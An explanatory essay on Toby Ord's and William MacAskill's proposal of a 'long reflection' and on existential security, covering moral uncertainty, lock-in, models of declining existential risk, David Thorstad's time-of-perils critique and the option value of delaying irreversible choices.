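# The Long Reflection and Existential Security

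## What the long reflection is and where the idea came from

The long reflection is a proposed period in humanity's future, lasting centuries or much longer, in which people would work out what is of value before taking any major irreversible step. Its main proponents are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who developed it at Oxford. Both helped to start effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and much of the debate about the proposal has taken place within that movement. People would first have to make civilization safe, because humanity might otherwise destroy itself within a few generations, before it could complete the reflection.

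Ord gave the idea its best-known form in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. He proposes a grand strategy for humanity in three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. *What is existential security*, a commentary on the chapter, reproduces this strategy. In the first phase, people reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe to a low level and build safeguards that keep it there. Ord compares the urgent part of this work to fighting the latest fire, and the lasting part to making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. He wants the total risk over the whole future to be small, though it need not be zero. In the second phase, people compare the futures open to them and judge which is best. In the third, they bring that future about.

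Ord explained this order in a March 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He said that people could start on the later phases now, but that only those alive during the dangerous period can secure the future, and they can leave the design of an ideal world to their descendants.

*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, quotes Ord as saying that the second phase, the reflection, should ultimately settle which kind of future is best. People would look for the true answer if moral questions have one, and otherwise for the answer they would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. Ord accepts that reasoning may never resolve some disputes, in which case he would settle for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. In an endnote he considers deals in which the holders of different worldviews divide the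 galaxies between them. He expects moral philosophy to play a large part in the reflection, with help from science, engineering, economics and political theory, because people would need to know which futures are feasible as well as which are good.

### Four background ideas

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by which he means all the futures humanity could ever create and the value of the best of them. A new technology does not add to this potential, which already included the futures the technology makes possible, so potential can only shrink. Extinction would destroy it, as would a collapse from which civilization could never recover or a dystopia from which nobody could escape. Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for fairly abrupt events. He told 80,000 Hours that if people drifted down a bad path for millions of years but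 could have turned back at any time, he would call that a failure to achieve our potential, not an existential catastrophe. Existential security alone does not protect against such drift, which is a large part of why Ord's strategy has a second phase. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, thought that people who survived the dangers would more likely than not choose a future far short of the best one available to them.

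Lock-in happens when some values or institutions become fixed for a very long time or for good. Ord's example is a small group that lives well, oppresses everyone else, and uses advanced surveillance, lie detection or genetic engineering to make its rule permanent. He counts the moment of lock-in as the existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. Something can persist for a long time without being locked in. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he had looked for plausible cases of technological lock-in and found almost none. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survives although a better layout exists. MacAskill doubts that the other layout is much better, and adds that anyone who expected to type for a million years would switch. Political lock-in is harder to dismiss, because rulers can want their system to last and can punish people who try to change it.

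Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, rather than about the facts. MacAskill explained it with a glass of beer in a January 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. The beer is 99 percent likely to be delicious and 1 percent likely to be poisoned. If the pleasure of drinking it is worth 1 and death is worth −D, the expected value of drinking is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × D, which is negative whenever D is greater than 99. Nearly everyone would leave the glass alone. Yet on moral questions, MacAskill says, people behave like football fans, picking a favourite theory and acting as if it were certainly right. He proposes that they treat moral doubt much as they treat the beer, by giving each moral view a probability, asking how good or bad an action is according to each view, and choosing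 the action with the highest probability-weighted total.

MacAskill describes several problems with this method. Two theories may share no common scale. For example, one condemns killing one person to save five, another requires it, and nothing in either theory determines which has more at stake. Some theories only rank actions, without specifying how much better one is than another. A theory that treats lying as infinitely wrong would dominate the sum even if someone gave it a probability of one in a million. The case for a long reflection can rest on the premise that people do not yet know which moral view is right and could learn more by waiting, even if these problems remain unsolved. MacAskill concludes from this premise that people should value both moral information and moral option value, which is the benefit of keeping choices open so that better moral understanding can guide them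 later.

Irreversible choices destroy this option value. Settling other star systems is the standard example. The settlements would lie light-years apart, and in *The Precipice* Ord worries about a federation of independent worlds, each drifting in its own cultural direction. If people on Earth came to regret the settlements, they would have great difficulty reversing them. Redesigning human biology is another example. Parents would pass the changes on to their children, and the redesigned people would be the ones left to judge whether it had been a mistake. Ord thinks humanity may need some of these steps to reach its full potential, but he wants them to come after the long reflection, or at least after enough reflection for people to understand fully what the particular change would do. The weaker condition would let a society make some decisions early, one at a time, while it continued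 to deliberate about the rest.

### From the 2018 interviews to *What We Owe the Future*

The January 2018 interview is the first substantial public text on the proposal. MacAskill began with the problem that people with different values picture different ideal futures, so they have no common purpose to work towards. He wanted an intermediate goal that all of them could endorse, and he proposed a world that has cut extinction risk to almost nothing and has "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". In that world, perhaps ten billion people would debate questions of value for 10,000 years, and during that time nobody would move to the stars or commit civilization to one particular form.

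He defended the length as proportionate to the time humanity may have ahead of it. Someone choosing a career should think for a while first, and a civilization has a far longer future than a person does. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life. The argument shows that such a delay would be short compared with the future, but it doesn't estimate how long moral inquiry takes. The figures in all the early texts come with a "perhaps" or a "maybe".

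MacAskill also told Wiblin and Harris that he would set up the period to lock in as little as possible, even about the method of moral inquiry. People would commit only to improvements that look good on almost any moral view, such as higher intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. If some questions stayed open at the end, he imagined a compromise in which one part of civilization pursued art and flourishing as common sense understands them while other parts pursued pure bliss.

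By September 2018 the 10,000 years had become "a million years or something", as MacAskill put it in an interview with Lucas Perry on the AI Alignment Podcast. *Quotes about the long reflection* (Aird, 2020) gives long extracts from the interview. MacAskill imagined a society that had learned to control highly capable AI systems and was tempted to tell them to work out what is right and do it. He called that reckless, although he has sympathy for moral realism, the view that moral questions have correct answers independent of what anyone thinks. In his version, the AI systems would supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience that bear on moral questions, while humans kept the final judgment or handed it over gradually across a very long time.

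In the same conversation, MacAskill considered a quicker alternative in which ten billion people each receive an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and then trade. He thought this would turn out fairly well, but he worried that if a correct moral view exists, many of the owners might miss it. He would hope that well-informed people with enough time would converge on it.

Hilary Greaves and colleagues brought the idea into academic philosophy in 2019, in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for theoretical questions about how to do the most good. Their wording, which Aird quotes, is more guarded than MacAskill's. The period would last "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and people would conduct it "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability", which made enhanced intelligence optional. Greaves and colleagues also left open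 whether humanity is or will be in a situation that warrants a long reflection, and how to organize one. They had little earlier work to draw on, and cited MacAskill's interview and an unpublished draft by Greg Lewis, *The not-so-Long Reflection?*. MacAskill kept the figure of tens of thousands of years in *William MacAskill*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he called the long reflection an indirect utopia. He argued that nobody can yet describe the best society, so people should aim for a world without scarcity or urgent problems, in which they could work out what the best society is.

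Ord's version in *The Precipice* is shorter and more familiar. In an endnote, he guesses that people should spend "centuries (or more)" before committing to one vision of the future, and longer still before a project such as settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach anyway. He compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, a set of intellectual projects that spread over several centuries and many fields while everyday life went on.

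Ord and MacAskill also differ on how much humanity may change before the reflection is finished. In January 2018 MacAskill placed a vast increase in intelligence before or during the reflection, because he considered it good on any moral view. Ord places major changes to the human condition after the reflection, or after enough of it to understand them. Both might accept a modest improvement in people's reasoning beforehand. But remaking the human mind would be part of the preparation on MacAskill's early account, whereas on Ord's it would be one of the questions the reflection has to settle.

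Ord's account is less clear about who would deliberate than about how long they would take. He writes of what "we" would do. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that he was taking the perspective of humanity, asking what all generations would do if they could coordinate as a single agent. Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, suggested that an actual long reflection might look like present-day politics, and Ord agreed that this was a serious challenge. He wants conclusions that people a thousand years later would still accept, and he thinks a settlement that only reflected where the powerful stopped fighting would fall short. The blog *Reading List Preview* uses Ord's own comparison with the Renaissance to criticize him on this point, since artists and scholars made the Renaissance, while most people alive at the time took no part in it and were never asked whether they wanted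 it. Ord names no body that would choose the participants or decide when the reflection was finished.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022, pp. 98–102) shifts the emphasis from one great debate to a society in which moral views can improve, which he calls a morally exploratory world. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) identifies two elements of such a world. One is political experimentalism, by which MacAskill means more cultural and intellectual diversity. The other is the charter city, which a government allows to run under its own rules, with Deng Xiaoping's experiments in China as the precedent. The review criticizes MacAskill for mentioning only this political experiment with approval and for passing over the Tiananmen massacre.

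Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes two more elements from the book: free speech, which allows better ideas to spread, and "fairly free migration", which allows people to leave societies they dislike for ones they prefer. MacAskill draws on John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who argued that liberty lets ideas and ways of life compete so that the best can win. Migration lets people who never read moral philosophy influence the result. The version in the 2018 interview, in which ten billion people debate, did not include this mechanism.

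In a passage of the book quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill also writes that if lock-in is going to happen either way, people should push for open-minded, morally exploratory values over narrow, unreflective ones. A reviewer in Prospect thought this was the right approach because it commits a society to reason, reflection and empathy without betting everything on one political, sexual or religious morality. But it would also give the values of open inquiry a protected place from the start.

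MacAskill's summary on the Dwarkesh Podcast is looser than any account from 2018 and gives no number of years or people. He said that before taking any drastic action that might lock in a set of values, society should let reason, empathy and debate guide which values it ends up with. He conceded that the best moral arguments probably have only a weak influence on what people believe.

Later writers have loosened the idea further. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who avoids the term "long reflection" because reflection might continue into the deep future and take up new, perhaps local, questions as they arise. MacAskill has since proposed viatopia, an intermediate state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future is.

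### What the pause would forbid

Ord says that life and progress would continue in most areas during the long reflection. A reader of the 2018 interviews could easily think that all change would stop, and one early commenter on Aird's collection understood the proposal to mean that nobody could even consider an action with long-term effects until the 10,000 years were over. Aird replied that people would hold off on an action only until they were confident that it was not a major, irreversible mistake. They could still do minor things and things they already had good reason to think beneficial.

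On this reading, an action falls under the ban only if it is large, hard to undo and of doubtful value. Eradicating a disease is permanent, but few people doubt that it is good, so it could go ahead. A charter city is of doubtful value, but it could also go ahead because a government can close it. A ban on all change would rule out both, along with most of the political experiments in *What We Owe the Future*. On either reading, the first expeditions to other stars would have to wait. Aird also doubted that everyone would have to take part, and suggested that the ten billion debaters might be those members of a larger population who were suited to the work, or might include people who helped only by keeping the economy running.

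The narrower ban still requires someone to decide which actions it covers and to stop people who take them anyway. The only body the commenter could imagine doing this was a totalitarian world government, which they assumed nobody intended. Aird replied that keeping existential risk low for the whole period poses roughly the same problem, so a civilization that had reached existential security would probably have solved part of it. He did not claim that anyone had a detailed solution.

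Critics have raised three main objections. The first, from the EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection*, is that almost eliminating existential risk would itself require people to make irreversible decisions they were supposed to postpone, about space settlement, global governance and cognitive enhancement. The second is that a pause of centuries or more would either break down when some group defected or require an authority powerful enough to become a tyranny. The third is that people who reflect in isolation from practical life may neither find moral truth nor come to agree. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) and *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) make this third objection in different ways.

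## What existential security means and whether it can be reached

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines existential security as a place "where existential risk is low and stays low". Keeping the risk low is much harder than making it low for a while. Even a small risk makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough future if it returns every century, so Ord sets his target for the total risk, the chance that an existential catastrophe happens at any time from now on.

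Let r₁ be the risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century, r₂ the risk in the following century if none has happened before then, and so on. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every century is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…, and the total risk is one minus that product. A society has reached existential security when the total risk, counted from its own time onwards, is small.

The EA Forum's reference entry *Existential security* defines the term slightly differently, as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". A society with a 1 percent risk this century would hardly be secure on that definition, but it could be on Ord's if the risk was falling fast enough. Nathan Alexander Sears uses the same term for a different idea, a security policy centred on human survival.

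### Preserving and protecting

Ord divides this work into an urgent part, preserving humanity's potential, and a lasting part, protecting it. Preserving it means working directly on the most pressing risks of the next few decades and making quick changes to norms and institutions. Ord expects protecting it to take major changes, including more patient and prudent institutions and a greater general ability to withstand disasters. He thinks people don't have to foresee every future danger, as long as they take new ones seriously as soon as they appear and either manage or avoid them.

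At one point Ord sums up the goal as avoiding immediate failure and making failure impossible. Aird thinks "impossible" overstates it, since Ord does not ask for zero risk and warns that pursuing it could do harm. Elsewhere Ord compares total existential risk to a fixed budget that must last for humanity's whole future. Each generation uses up some of what is left, and none of it can be replenished.

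### Why the risk has to keep falling

Suppose people cut existential risk to 1 percent per century and hold it there. An event with a 1-in-100 chance per century takes 100 centuries to happen on average, so humanity could expect about 10,000 more years. Ord points out that this is only 5 percent of the time humanity has already survived. The chance of lasting 100 centuries would be about 37 percent (0.99^100), and the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries about 1 in 23,000.

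Now suppose that the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on. Ord calculates the chance of surviving every century as

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46 percent.

The product stays above 90 percent, even though it has infinitely many factors below 1, because the risks have a finite sum. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, and here that sum is 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The total risk therefore cannot exceed 10 percent, however many centuries pass. The exact figure is a little lower, about 9.54 percent, because humanity faces the later risks only if it survives the earlier ones. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, the sum would grow without limit and the chance of survival would approach zero.

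Even a falling risk may not fall fast enough. If the risk were 1 percent in century 1, half of 1 percent in century 2, a third of 1 percent in century 3 and so on, the sum of the risks would again grow without limit, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. But the sum would grow so slowly that humanity would still have about a 79 percent chance of lasting a trillion years. If the future has an end, a path on which catastrophe is certain over infinite time could still be fairly safe.

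The starting level of risk also matters. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk per century started there and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving for good would be only about 17 percent. People need to preserve humanity's potential in order to lower the starting risk, and to protect it in order to make the risk decline from there.

Ord writes as if the risk per century must keep falling forever. Aird points out that a constant risk would also be enough if it were extremely low and the future were finite. If the last stars die in a trillion years and the risk until then is 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk would be about 1 percent. This constant risk is ten billion times lower than Ord's 1 percent per century, but a risk that began at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century would reach that level after about 220 centuries.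 People could then stop trying to reduce it. Aird also notes that the risk may rise now and then, as long as the general trend is downward.

Ord gives two main reasons to think that people could bring about a lasting decline in risk. The first is that some work lowers the risk in many centuries at once. An institution that finds and manages new dangers can go on doing so, and later generations can use what earlier ones learned about the risks. A constant effort could therefore produce a falling risk, whereas if every century's risks were separate, people would have to work harder and harder to make each century safer than the one before. Ord also suggests that there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. After people had found them all and learned to control them, technology would stop adding new risks. Neither reason gives an estimate of how fast the risk could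 fall, and the arithmetic above depends heavily on that speed.

### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such a decline. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues against people who believe both that existential risk is very high, around 20 percent this century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He argues that if the risk stays high, humanity probably has a short future, so people gain less by surviving this century.

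He begins with what he calls the Simple Model, which he takes from Ord. Let v be the value of one century of human existence, and suppose that every century has the same value. Let r be the risk of extinction in each century, also the same every time. Humanity survives to the end of century i with probability (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future, V, is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

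If r is 20 percent, V is 4v, so the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries. If r is 0.1 percent, V is 999v.

Suppose people today reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving brings the value of this century plus the expected value of the rest, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk starts at 20 percent or at 2 percent, and removing it altogether is worth one century.

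Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions. If people could cut the risk in every future century by 90 percent, from 20 percent to 2 percent, they would gain 45v. He also supposes that later centuries are better, with century n worth n² times as much as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 49,950v if it is 0.2 percent. In every version he tries with an unchanging risk, reducing the risk has high value only when the risk is low or when people can almost eliminate it for all time.

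He gets a different result when he lets the risk itself drop, as the time-of-perils hypothesis predicts. The astronomer Carl Sagan made this idea famous. He imagined civilizations on many worlds that invent powerful technology and either learn to limit its use or destroy themselves. In Thorstad's model the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including the present one, with risk r in each. Afterwards the risk drops to a lower constant level, r_l, and the safe future is worth V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

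f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The first term is the extra expected value during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than v. The second term is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. This century's risk is r, so f × r is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of then surviving the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries.

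The table gives some of Thorstad's results for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent per century.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the period lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about a 1-in-70,000 chance of getting through it, so the safety that follows adds little expected value. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. The person should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

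Even the safest future in the table falls short of existential security. At a constant risk of 0.01 percent per century, humanity would last about a million years on average, and a catastrophe would almost certainly happen eventually. If the risk is high today, security in Ord's sense requires a larger and more lasting drop than any in the table.

### Whether the risk will fall

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad replies that future technology will be far more powerful than ours, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how people will learn to control these technologies soon. In a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) concluded that the time-of-perils hypothesis was "probably false". In the published paper he claims only that the arguments for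 it are inconclusive. He examines three, which appeal to growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space.

Sagan and Ord both say that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals change little. Thorstad finds this too vague to justify expecting a large, rapid fall in risk. He argues that a country with 5 percent of the world's people already has a reason to protect them, and a united humanity would have only twenty times as many to protect. Unity could therefore make existential risk at most twenty times more important to those in charge, which he considers far less than the hypothesis needs. But this calculation concerns how much people would care about the risk, and the risk itself might fall by more. Rivalry between states causes some of the danger, including that of nuclear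 war, and ending the rivalry could remove most of that part. Thorstad also expects voters to reject any government that is much more patient than they are, and this objection is harder to answer.

The argument from wealth is the most developed. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should spend more on safety. The result is what economists call a Kuznets curve, in which a harm rises and then falls as a society grows richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk in 2020. Thorstad objected that consumption caused the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas the dangers that worry most people come from technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI. He added that safety technology can be dangerous too, since people who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it.

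Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer a newer model that they believe withstands this criticism. In the model, each advance in technology raises the risk unless people give up some consumption for safety. A planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up nothing at first, so the risk rises, but later gives up more and more, so the risk falls. If the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough as people get richer, the risk falls exponentially and humanity has some chance of surviving for good. In a borderline case the risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow to give humanity that chance. In one simulation the risk is about 0.1 percent per year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

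The 65 percent is an illustration, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see. They also assume that, as technology advances, people can always lower the risk without consuming less. If this were false, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. Their most important assumption is that the planner chooses well. Thorstad had objected to this assumption in the earlier version, because safety benefits everyone and each country would rather let others pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn some of their results.

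Their model also suggests that people could not become secure just by halting technology. If dangerous technologies already exist, a halt would freeze the risk at its present level, and a constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe. A halt would be the safest choice only if the danger came entirely from discovering new technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth is usually above zero.

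Space settlement would protect humanity from disasters that strike one planet, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, a tiny part of the one in six he estimates for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that a few settlers on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligent machine, or from people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen. A reader of the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that Martian settlers would live behind airlocks and would have warning of a pandemic on Earth. Thorstad agreed that settlements would help with many lesser catastrophes. The distance between stars might protect people better, but he expects interstellar settlement to take many millennia. Ord's strategy also postpones it until after the reflection, so people following that strategy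 could not use it to become secure first.

Thorstad's papers leave out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, because he considers it too complicated to cover alongside the others. Another commenter on the forum version relied heavily on this argument. They expected advanced societies to detect and block new diseases cheaply, and AI systems to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The commenter put the chance of reaching such a stable state above 50 percent, which would give civilization a very long expected future. But they did not explain how people would survive the technology that such a system requires long enough to set it up.

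### Uncertainty about the risk

Other critics object to Thorstad's use of a constant risk because people do not know what the risk is, and humanity's long survival would be evidence that it was lower than they feared. A commenter on the forum version compared this to a basketball team that forecasters expect to win 30 percent of its games. If the team wins more than half, it was probably better than they thought rather than repeatedly lucky.

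Suppose people think the risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.01 percent in every century. Their expected risk for this century is then about 10 percent. If humanity survives ten centuries, they should think it much more likely that the lower figure was right. Their expected risk for the next century should then be only about 2 percent, a fall of four-fifths, even though nobody has made the world safer.

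This weakens Thorstad's case for a short future, but it does less to support the value of reducing risk. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that reducing risk helps most if the danger is temporary, because people in a permanently dangerous world will probably lose the future later anyway, and people in a world that was always safe had little risk to reduce. Someone who averages over these cases could easily combine the large reduction in risk possible in a dangerous world with the long future of a safe one, and so overestimate the value of reducing risk.

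*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, distinguishes risks that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroid strikes, from risks that come with a single transition. The invention of superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if humanity survived it, that danger might not return. A constant risk of 0.1 percent per year, which the Stern Review on climate change used, implies less than a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The critique considers that estimate of survival much too low and puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked why it was not 0.5 or 50 percent, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgment.

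The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a small probability is enough. If a credible model with a 1 percent chance of being right gives the future enormous value, then the expected value is enormous, even if every other model implies low stakes. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that anyone can name an unlikely future with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He thinks that people must first argue that a hypothesis deserves a probability as high as 1 percent. The time-of-perils hypothesis combines four claims, and each makes the whole less likely:

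- Existential risk is now 10 to 20 percent per century.
- It will drop within a few centuries.
- It will fall to a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of its present level.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years.

Yetter-Chappell answered that he was making a point about how expected value works. He added that the published paper had called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive" without arguing that its probability was negligible. He also thinks the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols. In a forum comment, Thorstad grants that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would make risk reduction astronomically valuable. But he says that doubt about the time of perils is one of several doubts about longtermism, the view that the best actions are those that most benefit the far future, and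 that each reduces the estimated value further.

The value of reducing risk depends heavily on how low the later risk goes, as the table above shows. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 percent, a 10 percent cut is worth 160v, and a 1 percent chance of being in that situation adds only 1.6v. If the later risk were one in 100 million per century, the same 1 percent chance would add 16,000v. Yetter-Chappell's argument therefore works best for the most extreme versions of the hypothesis, which Thorstad finds least plausible. It could also justify working towards security without showing that security is likely. This matters for Ord's strategy because the long reflection, as he describes it, can start only if people become secure.

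### How people could tell that they were secure

People could not observe existential security directly, because it depends on risks in centuries that have not happened yet. A long run without catastrophe would be weak evidence. A society with a constant risk of 1 percent per century has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten centuries, so a thousand safe years would hardly distinguish it from a perfectly safe society. To rule out a 1 percent risk with 95 percent confidence, people would need about 300 centuries without a catastrophe, three times as long as the reflection MacAskill first proposed. Even then, a new technology could suddenly change the risk.

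They would also have to rely on forecasts, and today's forecasters disagree even about this century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a tournament in which superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent. Experts on the dangers put it at 6 percent. At an Oxford conference on global catastrophes in 2008, the median estimate was 19 percent.

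The disagreement widens over longer periods. Sepulveda-Jimenez used three kinds of statistical model and the forecasts from the same tournament to estimate the chance that civilization will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The central estimates ran from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, and almost all the difference came from the choice of model. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that such a figure mostly reflects what the modeller assumed about how risk changes over time. A society deciding whether it was secure would face the same problem over a far longer period, because it would have to make an assumption about whether the risk would keep falling.

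Ord's account suggests a more practical test. He asks only that people deal with new dangers as they appear, so they could check whether their institutions had noticed each past danger early and whether the safeguards had outlasted the governments that set them up. They could also check whether researchers were still discovering dangerous technologies. A good record on both points would be better evidence than survival alone, because people would learn something about the causes of the risk. But building up such a record would take many new dangers, any of which might cause the catastrophe.

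Whoever made this judgment would have great influence over when the reflection began. *Democratising Risk*, which criticizes how scholars study existential risk, urges them to state the moral and empirical assumptions behind their analyses and to open the judgment to more people. The moral assumptions here include how much total risk is acceptable. In Ord's example, humanity still has nearly a one-in-ten chance of losing its future. One person might accept that and begin the reflection at once, while another might want to wait until the remaining risk was only 1 percent. That wait would take about 22 centuries in the example, and humanity would face most of the total risk during it.

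## Why reflect before acting, and what waiting costs

A society that had become secure would still need a reason to deliberate for centuries before it used its safety to build anything lasting. The reason MacAskill gave in the 2018 interviews rests on five premises:

1. Past generations held terrible moral views with great confidence.
2. People today probably hold some too.
3. Some of the choices ahead are irreversible.
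4. Reflection can improve people's moral views.
5. Delay is cheap compared with what is at stake.

If all five premises are true, people should reflect before they make the irreversible choices. MacAskill conceded that this conclusion sounds self-serving coming from a moral philosopher, but he thinks anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

### Moral error, past and present

*Quotes about the long reflection* includes MacAskill's main example, Aristotle. He was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could have good things in life only if others were slaves. Wiblin and Harris add Immanuel Kant, an early supporter of universal democracy and international cooperation. Kant also believed that women had no place in civil society, that the law should protect illegitimate children less than others, and that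 some races had more moral worth than others. Both men thought about ethics for much of their lives, so intelligence and effort are not enough to prevent grave moral mistakes.

Aristotle and people today cannot both be right about slavery, so at least one confident society has been badly wrong. That is enough to undermine confidence in present moral views, even without assuming that moral views have improved. A sceptic could object that people call past views errors only because they now disagree with them, and that Aristotle may have been right if present views are unreliable. But the argument holds whichever society was wrong.

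MacAskill suggests judging moral theories partly by their record, as scientists judge theories by their predictions. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of utilitarianism, supported education and the vote for women when few others did. Bentham also defended sexual freedom, in writings so controversial that some were still unpublished two centuries later. Their record suggests that some ways of thinking about ethics lead to fewer mistakes than others. MacAskill admits that the sample is small. The test also relies on present opinion to decide what counts as a mistake, so it cannot reveal mistakes that people still make.

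The argument that people today are also morally mistaken is mostly an induction from this history. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, argues that people who settled space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, that sixty years ago they would have taken racial segregation, and that today they might take factory farming. Earlier societies also thought they had avoided major moral errors. The induction is not conclusive, because each corrected error leaves one fewer to find. But anyone who thinks none are left would have to explain why the process finished just now, and many people already consider factory farming a serious wrong.

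Disagreement among philosophers supports the same conclusion without relying on history. Totalism, a leading theory of population ethics, measures the value of a population by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding. Suppose a civilization creates a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, and the threshold is 2. The total is +1 trillion under totalism and −1 trillion under the critical-level theory. Philosophers have not settled whether filling galaxies with such lives would be magnificent or terrible.

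Some of the coming choices also raise questions that earlier generations never had to consider. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that many companies were trying to build AI as capable as humans with no picture of a good society in which people live alongside trillions of AI beings. He added that he is a moral philosopher and has "no clue" what that society looks like.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

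Moral error does the most damage when people cannot undo it, as might happen if they settled distant star systems or redesigned human biology. To see how much a society could gain by waiting, suppose it is deciding whether to settle other galaxies. It gives a 60 percent probability to a moral view on which settlement is worth +100, and 40 percent to a view on which it is worth −100. Staying at home is worth 0 on both views.

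If the society decides now, its best choice is to settle, with an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If it could first learn which view was correct, it would settle only if that was the favourable one, and the expected value would be 0.6 × 100 = 60. The difference of 40 is the moral option value of waiting, before subtracting any value lost to delay.

Real reflection would sometimes give the wrong answer. If it identified the correct view 80 percent of the time, the expected value of waiting would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 40, still twice the value of deciding now. But if it was right only 60 percent of the time, the expected value would be 20, and the society would gain nothing from waiting. Waiting to reflect is therefore worthwhile only if people's later judgment is more reliable than their present best guess.

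MacAskill thinks people can make at least some progress in moral philosophy. He also points out that a society with mistaken values gets no warning from experience like the one an engineer gets when a bridge falls down. If moral truths exist, he says, people can discover them only by reflection. This makes reflection more important but progress harder to confirm, since people who reflected badly would get no warning either.

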